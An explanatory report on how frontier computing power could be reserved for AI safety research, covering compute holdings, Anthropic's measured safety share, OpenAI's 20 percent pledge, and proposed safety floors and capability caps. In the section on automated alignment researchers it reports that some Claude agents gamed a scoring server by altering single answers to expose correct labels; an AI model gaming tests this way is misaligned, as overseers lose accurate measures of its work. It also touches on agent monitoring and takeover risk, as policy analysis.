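# Reserving frontier computing power for AI safety research: how it could be allocated, and what past public schemes show

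## What is frontier compute, and how is it shared out now?

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. The most capable models need very large clusters of specialised chips, and a few companies own or lease most of those clusters. Frontier compute means the chips in those companies' clusters. The companies decide for themselves how to divide it among serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer, and until recently they told the public almost nothing about the split.

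Some people want to keep part of the stock for safety research. A reservation is any rule or promise to do so. It could be a company's pledge, a legal minimum share (a safety floor), or a public pool to which outside researchers apply. Safety research is work that makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and alignment research, which is work on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Capability research is work that makes models more able.

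### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and most of the computation needed to make or use one is multiplying those numbers by others. In training, the chips repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjust the parameters slightly. A large training run can use thousands of chips for weeks, connected by links fast enough for them to work as one machine.

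Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A single answer takes little compute, but hundreds of millions of users want answers every day, so serving them takes a lot of compute for as long as they keep asking. Researchers also use inference to test models, to generate training data, and to have a model attempt a problem many times so that they can train it on the attempts that worked.

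Computing power is usually counted in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip (GPU stands for graphics processing unit). Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them to a common standard, usually Nvidia's H100. The research group Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, as described in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures measure peak performance, and real workloads get less out of the chips.

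Research teams use this compute mostly to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers as the source of ideas and compute as the means of finding out which ones work, so neither is much use without the other. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. On that formula, doubling compute while holding labour fixed increases the pace by about 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it. The exponents are a modelling choice, but the formula shows why a company whose AI systems already do much of the research labour would want more chips.

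### One pool of chips

The same chip can serve customers or run safety experiments, because the two uses differ mainly in software and data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described its compute in its 2026 stock-market filing as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The economist Li Gan quotes the phrase in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and builds a model on it. In the model's starting allocation, capability research gets 50 percent of a lab's compute, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. Because the shares must total 100 percent, giving more to safety leaves less for capability research or customers.

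The right way to price a GPU-hour is by its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use the company could have made of it. An hour may look free to a safety team inside the company because nobody bills the team, but the company has given up a sale or a capability experiment to provide it. If the chip would otherwise have been idle, the opportunity cost is close to zero.

A company can't always switch its computing power easily from one use to another. As Gan notes, Anthropic warns investors in the same filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that fits them badly. A cluster designed for a giant training run may not be ideal for serving millions of short requests. Such mismatches matter over a few weeks, but probably matter less for a rule that applies year after year, because the company can plan its next clusters with the rule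 in mind.

### Who holds it

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly rent compute from such companies. Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI laboratories use, because much of it goes to cloud customers or to choosing the posts and advertisements people see.

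Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the fullest estimates of who uses AI compute, though the group labels it as more tentative than its usual work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a figure derived from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that the company disclosed. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. The estimates for the laboratories inside Google and Meta are less certain. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million, and thinks that Meta's laboratory was probably not the leader. Together, the five used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, and uses such as recommender systems and biology.

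One percent of OpenAI's fleet at that date was 17,000 H100-equivalents. Running continuously, they would supply about 149 million GPU-hours a year.

These figures for holdings are a year old, and the stock grows fast enough for that to matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total grew threefold. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

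Demand for compute still exceeds supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the big cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, but judged that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. By May the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent in the year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic had by then agreed to rent a whole data centre of some 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

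### Why supply is fixed in the short run

A company that runs short of computing power can't order more for next month. Data centres need land, power connections and chips that manufacturers have often sold in advance, and the owners want long contracts before they build. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which has to start paying when the planes arrive, even if the seats are empty. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It has signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, and Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that it has also committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon.

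Companies can buy compute short-term, but at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute that cost well above its long-term rates. Strauss and O'Reilly write that this spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in one quarter to a loss of $567 million in the next.

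The effects of a reservation depend heavily on how much notice companies get. A rule that took effect next month would mostly move existing chips away from customers or capability research. With two years' notice, a company could contract for extra capacity to cover the reserved share, so it would spend more money instead of cutting research or leaving customers unserved. But if chip production had become the limit, one company's extra chips would leave fewer for others.

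### The one measured safety share

Anthropic is the only frontier company that has published a measurement of how much of its compute goes to safety. It did so on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together. The company published three kinds of figures, and the most detailed account of them is a Korean summary by Park Jung-hwan, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

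Two of the three concern AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, and led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of it. None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform. Automatic monitors checked all of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002 percent of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

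Over the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. Anthropic said it measures this because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The company also discussed reserving resources for safety as one use for such figures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

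The figure comes from using a classifier, a program that labels each piece of work by type, to sort a week's research computing and then adding up the compute in each category. Park notes that for an outsider to check the result, Anthropic would have to publish the category definitions along with the numbers, and somebody would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to verify figures like this one. Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that companies regularly disclose all their GPU-hours and that auditors check the disclosures.

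A single week of data is limited evidence, because a large training run starting or finishing that week would change the safety share even if safety teams kept the same number of chips. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as "safety", and much of the work is hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. There is no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell whether 6 percent was a rise or a fall. Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to change if the industry coordinated on a slower pace.

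Secondary accounts differ on what a companion figure of 12 percent measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research, while the table in Park's summary seems to present it as safety's share of that AI-driven research. The EconoTimes version seems more likely because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit requires knowing that share.

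### Six percent of what?

The 6 percent is a share of research compute. Compute that serves customers is outside the sum, so safety's share of everything the company runs must be lower. To convert one into the other, multiply by the fraction of all compute that goes to research:

safety share of total = safety share of research × research share of total

No public figure is available for that last fraction in the week in question. Gan comes closest, calculating from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts (almost certainly Anthropic's, since Gan quotes its filing elsewhere) that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took exactly 73 percent, then 6 percent of research compute would be about 4.4 percent of the total. Since 73 percent is a minimum, research's share could be higher, and at 90 percent the result would be 5.4 percent. The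 result could also be below 4.4 percent, because some of the compute not used for paying customers goes to internal uses other than research. A reasonable estimate is between 4 and 6 percent of the total, with 6 percent as the maximum if all the safety work falls within the research budget.

Shares of compute set aside for safety are easy to miscompare because they use different denominators. Gan's model lab devotes 5 percent of all its compute to safety, which amounts to 9 percent of its research compute, or 1.5 times Anthropic's share on the same basis. The 5 percent figure alone makes the lab's share seem smaller than Anthropic's. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent was a share of the compute the company had secured up to that date.

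A small share can also be a large amount. If the July week was typical and spending follows chip use, the 4.4 percent share came to around $440 million of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026. That is about what the company spent on compute for all purposes in 2023. If the stock of compute quadruples every year, a safety team with a constant share gets four times as much every year. Whether that is enough depends on whether the problems grow as fast, and capability research is growing at the same rate.

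### Why a company might spend too little

The main argument for outside intervention is that a company bears the full cost of a safety experiment but gets only part of the benefit. As an invented example, suppose an experiment would use GPU-hours that the company could otherwise sell for $1 million. It would reduce the risk of a serious accident by enough to be worth $5 million to everyone combined, including $400,000 to the company in avoided lawsuits and retained customers. The experiment is well worth doing, but a company that considers only its own accounts won't do it, because it would give up $1 million to gain $400,000. Economists call the $4.6 million that goes to other people a positive externality.

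There are good reasons to expect the company's part to be small. Most people a dangerous model could hurt are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. Safety findings are also easy to copy, so a company that publishes a better way to test for deception has paid for its rivals' safety as well as its own. Competition makes this worse, because while one company uses chips for safety, a rival may be using its own to build its next model. Gan cites economic models, going back to Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, of why developers in a race may neglect safety.

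Companies do have selfish reasons for some safety work. Businesses won't pay for an agent that deletes their files, and a public accident can bring in regulators. So the shortfall should be small where safety work also improves the product, and largest for work on rare or future dangers, where the benefits are spread over everyone. The argument also gives no basis for judging whether 6 percent is too low or 20 percent too high, and it applies to researchers' salaries as much as to chips.

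If a government decides to correct the shortfall, it can use tools it has already used for other scarce resources, such as radio frequencies. A set-aside reserves part of the supply for a named class of users, such as a million GPU-hours for which only safety researchers may bid or apply. A bidding credit leaves the whole supply open to everyone but gives favoured bidders a discount if they win. With a 25 percent credit, a safety group that wins with a bid of $100 pays $75. The set-aside guarantees that the favoured class gets the compute, even when someone else would have put it to far more valuable use. Under a bidding credit, a capability team can still win by bidding enough, so safety groups may end up with nothing.

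Both tools require somebody to decide who counts as a safety researcher, and that decision is worth money. This creates a risk of capture, where a public scheme is bent to serve those it regulates, funds or favours. Capture can happen without bribery. A company under a 10 percent safety floor could lobby for a definition of safety research wide enough to cover work it already planned to do, and then meet the floor without reallocating any chips.

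## Does safety research lack compute?

Reserving compute for safety research helps only if researchers could make good use of more than they have. Safety teams at AI companies work for employers with enormous clusters, while most university and nonprofit researchers have a handful of chips. Government evaluators need fairly few chips, but those chips must be very secure.

### What the work needs

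A lot of safety research needs little compute. The experiments in *ThinkSafe* (2026), which makes reasoning models safer by training them on text they generate themselves, all ran on two H100s. Theoretical work and many experiments on small models that anyone can download need almost no compute.

The compute a safety experiment needs grows with the size of the model under study and the number of times researchers have to run it. In one common method, researchers deliberately train a model to lie or pursue a hidden goal, then check whether their detection methods catch it. With a small model this can take a few hours on one chip, but a small model may not be capable of the kind of deception that worries people. Researchers learn more from running the same test on a model near the frontier, but they need many chips for every variant.

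Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal signals, also needs a lot of computing power. Researchers record the signals while the model reads a large amount of text, and often train a second network to sort them into recognisable concepts. Tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power because a single attempt can last hours, and testers need thousands of attempts to find behaviour that occurs once in a thousand.

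### Universities and nonprofits

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. These limits rule out most research that needs a lot of compute.

Academics complain about a lack of compute less than one might expect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that compute was not their main constraint. More of them named talent than compute as important to their projects. The CSET team told AIhub that academics without much compute had "already figured out how to work without it", by choosing subfields and projects that need little. So academics may complain little and still need more compute. Someone who has never had 500 chips is unlikely to have a project ready that needs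 them, and a new pool might be half empty in its first year for that reason alone. The survey also covered AI researchers in general, not just those working on safety, and it predates agents that can run experiments by themselves.

Citation counts are also inconclusive. Hao, Huang and colleagues found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) that papers using more compute tended to get more citations. A study of language-processing papers, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), reached the conclusion stated in its title. Well-funded groups can afford both better-known researchers and more chips, so a correlation can't show whether the researchers or the chips led to the citations.

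Charities and companies already offer outsiders compute, mostly in small amounts. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives safety researchers free use of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed. That is equivalent to roughly 25 H100s, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In April 2025 the cluster had 256 A100s, but the center was taking no new applications, and its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, gave priority to professors because capacity was limited. Demand evidently exceeded supply then, though the later cut to 80 could reflect less money or less use.

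Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service for safety work on openly available models. *After the Award* (2026) lists access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for outside researchers, along with Google cloud credits. The US government's much broader pilot research pool reached about 900 teams in two and a half years.

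A researcher who needs more compute can try to raise money and rent chips. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, expects to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone, but thinks it is short of people who can find and judge good projects, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A reserved pool would need the same sort of people to decide who gets computing time. Renting also has drawbacks, including rising prices, weak security and the risk of losing access, according to *I. Local Compute*, a call for proposals from the Foresight Institute, a charity that funds science and safety projects.

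### Testers and governments

Outside organisations that test frontier models are short of time with the models and access to them, which a free cluster wouldn't provide. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who get days instead of weeks with a model before release. They often share one connection to it, with a cap on how many requests they can send. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and costly tests all feel "downstream" of companies letting testers in voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side".

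Chan is probably right that access is the deeper problem, but access depends partly on compute. An unreleased model normally runs on its developer's own chips, so a cap on testers' requests limits their use of those chips as well as the model. A reservation could loosen the cap if it required the developer to serve testers' requests. Chips in a public data centre would help only if the developer also agreed to run its model there.

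Governments face a similar difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body. It cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 top-end chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even 512 H100s would be about 0.03 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Tests have grown since that estimate, but even ten times as many chips would be a small number.

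Protecting the cluster is the expensive part. Some tests require a full copy of the model, which hostile states would like to steal, so the memo proposes a facility that could withstand their attacks. It estimates that the facility would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, including a technical staff of 80 to 150. CAISI's budget in mid-2025 was $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year.

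Governments' access to unreleased models has improved a little. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that a June 2026 executive order provides for developers to give agencies up to 30 days to test new models' hacking abilities before release. Agencies still need enough skilled staff to run the tests.

### Nine agents and five days

The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. OpenAI turned down a safety team's requests for compute, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress was "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their solution was to use compute for some of the work that researchers would otherwise do.

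The experiment, published in April 2026, concerned a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train models more capable than themselves, and researchers imitate that situation with two models. A weak model plays the human supervisor and labels training examples, some of them wrongly. A stronger model then learns from those labels. The aim is to get the strong model to do as well as if all the labels had been correct, and the score is the "performance gap recovered":

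gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct labels. A student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so that each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace, a vague starting direction, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that scored its attempts. They chose their own experiments and scored 0.97 after five days and 800 cumulative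 hours. Running the agents and training the small models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit as many attempts as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

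The best method also worked on new datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their crude scoring in that trial was partly to blame.

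The agents cost $18,000 in total, about as much as two people would have. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic researchers paid human participants in a later study, two people working eight-hour days for a week would cost about $17,000. But nearly all the money spent on the agents went on computing. A company with enough chips can run ten times as many agents next week, but it can't hire eighteen more experienced researchers that quickly.

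This changes how much compute a safety team could use. In Greenblatt's formula for the pace of software progress, labour and compute are separate inputs. If agents did all the labour, extra compute could supply both, and doubling it could double the pace. Anthropic's safety work may have used around $440 million of compute in the third quarter of 2026. At $22 an hour, the cost of running such agents on experiments with tiny models, that amount would keep about 9,000 of them working day and night, with nothing left for other safety work.

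### How far one task carries the argument

Anthropic admits that the problem it picked was unusually well suited to automation because a single number measures success. In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents devised training methods and tested them on small models, with about 30 minutes on one H200 chip for each method. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

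For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans had one attempt each, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. They also made some progress with the April failure on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought that model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

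This work used very little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and at half an hour each, training them comes to about 800 GPU-hours, not counting the tests or the compute used to run the agents. One percent of OpenAI's fleet could supply that in three minutes, so these experiments don't by themselves justify a large reservation. The case for one depends on future work, such as studying the harder faults, some of which Chen and colleagues expect to appear only when a model works on a task for days. That would take many long runs, probably on much larger models.

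There is also a kind of alignment research that more agents might not speed up at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can check the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they can't agree on what a good answer looks like. Capability research is mostly crisp, since researchers can check whether a model scores higher. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a very capable model would do something terrible once released, but they can't safely release it to find out. They have to infer the answer from indirect tests, and people often judge such inferences wrongly.

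Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will make the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand agents could produce a thousand studies that seem to confirm each other but share one flaw. Extra compute for this work increases the need for skilled people to check the output. Anthropic similarly expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them.

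Researchers disagree about how much agents still need human ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This may be because Chen's agents had fixed tests to improve on, whereas in *Aligning Autoresearch* the job was to invent the tests. On this evidence, compute can replace a good deal of researchers' time once somebody has decided what to measure, but much less before then. Nobody has measured how much of alignment work falls into each stage.

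### Telling the shortages apart

A funder could test whether safety research is short of compute or of skilled people. Suppose it received 100 good applications for large amounts of compute, had enough for only 50, and chose the winners by lottery. If compute were the constraint, the winners should produce clearly better work over the next year than the losers. If skilled people were the constraint, many winners would leave some of their computing time unused, or repeat their old experiments on a bigger model and learn little.

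Model access needs a separate trial because extra chips don't provide it. A company could lift the request cap for some testers and not others, giving each group the same number of days. If the uncapped group found dangerous behaviour that the others missed, the cap was hindering the testing. If time was the main limit for both groups, longer access would help more than extra compute.

A company should already have records that help show what limits its safety research. Safety jobs that wait days for chips suggest a shortage of compute, while idle chips and unfilled posts suggest a shortage of people. To test whether good ideas and judgement are the limit, the company could give its research agents ten times the compute and see what improves. If the agents scored higher only on the tests they were practising on, the extra compute would have done very little for safety.

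## What shares of compute have been promised or proposed for safety?

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety, but within a year it had closed the team that expected to use that compute. Outside groups have since proposed other shares, mostly in the second half of 2026. One of the best-developed plans limits capability research but reserves no compute for safety.

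### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI announced the pledge and a new team, Superalignment, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems far smarter than they are. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It described the team as its main research bet on the problem but expected many teams to contribute.

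*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the special allocation. It drew instead on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which was reviewed quarterly, and got far less than 20 percent. OpenAI's researchers could request extra chips between reviews, known as "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The team did publish some work, including an early version of the weak-to-strong experiments that Anthropic's agents later took up. One source said the shortage of chips had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

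Nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent, according to the same source. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned days later. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, moving the remaining members to other work. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute".

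That summer, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company answered that it had promised at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over "a multi-year period", and that it was keeping the promise. It also said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that many teams would contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superhuman AI, and "AI safety" in the 2024 answer is a much wider category. It could include tests of current products or filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. If those count, OpenAI could refuse every request from the Superalignment team and still meet its commitment. The four years also run until July 2027, so the company can say that the deadline hasn't passed. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is meeting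 the commitment because it hasn't published a measurement of its safety compute.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is easy to confuse with the pledge, but it covers watching models while they work, which is a safeguard and not research. If such an overhead applied to everything a company ran, monitoring would use a sixth of its compute. A company that could count monitoring towards a safety floor might therefore meet most of a 20 percent requirement without doing any extra research.

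### What the wording was worth

The words "secured to date" made the pledge much smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, so that the pledge covered 20, and that its total then tripled every year. The reserved share of the total after *t* years would be:

share = 20% / 3^t

That gives a share of 6.7 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.7 percent after three. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's actual growth through 2025 was closer to fourfold a year, which would reduce the share to 5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two.

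The four-year period made the pledge even vaguer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the company's total compute jumps once a year, from 100 units to 300, 900 and 2,700. Over four years, that adds up to 4,000 unit-years. If the company reserves 20 units for safety throughout, it uses 80 unit-years, or 2 percent of the total. If it provides 5 units a year, it uses 20 unit-years, or 0.5 percent.

A company with a promise like this does best by waiting, because the promised amount becomes a smaller share of its computing power. Providing all 20 unit-years in the first year would take a fifth of that power, but providing them in the fourth would take 0.7 percent. Safety researchers would get the same amount of computing either way, but if the company waited, they would get it three years later, when the models they needed to study had become much larger. "Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI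 had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the base somewhat.

A pledge of 20 percent of the company's compute each year would have come to 540 units in the fourth year, 27 times as much. The later proposals mostly avoid this problem by basing the share on current compute.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the Institute for Progress' count, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Pacing means delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. Several groups responded with plans for moving compute away from capability research, and safety research is only one of the places where they would send it. The main terms, with OpenAI's pledge for comparison, are these:

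| Promise or proposal | Size | Share of what | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, July 2023 | 20 percent for safety | Compute secured by that date, over four years | At once | OpenAI |
| Two floors, August 2026 | 25 percent for published safety research, starting near 5 percent; 70 percent for customers | All of a company's compute | When the government orders it | Outside auditors, under a government rule |
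| Cap, November 2026 | At most 15 percent for capability research | All of a company's compute | From January 2027 | Companies and an outside auditor at first, perhaps the law later |
| Index-linked commitment, November 2026 | 25 percent for safety, then rising | A company's compute | By the time AI reaches a set score | Companies, or government pressure on them |
| Conditional reallocation, 2026 | No figure | Compute and staff used for the riskiest automated research | When that research passes a risk threshold | Government incentives |

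Only the August plan describes a safety floor in detail. It appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group wrote the proposals in about a week. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers, so that it kept earning money, and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. It could do the safety research itself or donate the compute to outside nonprofits to do it. The company would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of the code, so that it gained little by passing off capability research as safety research.

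The safety floor would begin at around 5 percent of compute. AI Futures Project chose a share low enough to do little harm even if companies managed to spend all of it on capability. The government would raise the floor only once the rules were producing more safety progress than capability progress.

Anthropic's safety work probably already uses between 4 and 6 percent of its compute, so the starting floor might not require it to reassign any chips to safety. The publication rule would affect the company more. But a 25 percent floor would be four to six times the share Anthropic probably uses now. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, that floor would have been 425,000 H100-equivalents.

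AI Futures Project also assumes that safety research would produce some advances in capability, called spillovers. In modelling the plan, it treats the 25 percent of compute for safety as advancing capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research. That would double the effective share for capability research, from 5 percent to 10. The plan's effect on the pace of AI depends heavily on the size of this spillover, which is assumed rather than measured.

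The group would prefer a limit on the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, to a fixed share of compute. A constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could do more of the safety research themselves. A risk limit might reward a company for choosing a safer design, which a compute share doesn't. But a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, while a compute rule would apply to every frontier company equally. Shares are also easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe.

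### Floors and caps

A safety floor sets a minimum amount of computing power for safety research, while a cap on capability research limits how much a company may use to make models stronger. Both can be set as percentages of the same pool of chips. A company under a floor must give safety research its share but can choose what to cut to provide it. A cap reduces capability research without guaranteeing more for safety, because the company chooses what to expand instead.

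The table below applies each rule to the starting split in Gan's model lab.

| Rule and the company's response | Capability research | Customers | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 25% safety floor, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 25% safety floor, taken from capability research | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 15% capability cap, freed compute goes to customers | 15% | 80% | 5% |
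| 15% capability cap, freed compute goes to safety | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Both floors in the August plan | 5% | 70% | 25% |

In the fourth row, a strict cap takes 35 percent of the company's compute away from capability research but adds nothing to safety. This is also the company's most profitable response to a cap, as long as customers want more compute than it can supply. By contrast, the floor in the second row gives safety five times as much compute, but the company keeps building stronger models just as fast as before.

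The main proposal for a cap comes from Dean and Larsen, who also belong to the AI Futures Project. They would limit capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027. They illustrate the idea with a company that cuts capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent, slightly above the proposed cap. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for programs that check for misuse rises from 4 to 11 percent. Research that does little for capability, including safety research, also rises from 4 to 11 percent, so it receives only about 7 of the 45 percentage points freed.

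These numbers illustrate the rule and don't predict what companies would do. Each remaining use grows by a factor of about 2.7 because the calculation keeps the old proportions among them. A real company could give safety much more or nothing at all. Even the 11 percent needn't all be safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose leaving both narrow safety work and narrow product development outside a cap. One reason they give is that companies could then use the remaining compute to improve safety, but a cap wouldn't require it.

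A cap can also limit safety research. Dean and Larsen count any work that advances capability as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. A safety team doing such work would have to compete for compute under the cap with people building the next model. Westover and Sheffield note that the rule might be easier to run without the exemption for narrow safety work, but dropping it would force more safety research to compete in the same way.

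A cap could still help safety teams by giving them more time before stronger models arrive. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that their cap would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use that term for a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting capability research from 64 percent of compute to 15 percent leaves it with a little under a quarter of what it had. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, capability research would return to its old amount after about 12 and a half months. Dean and Larsen think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

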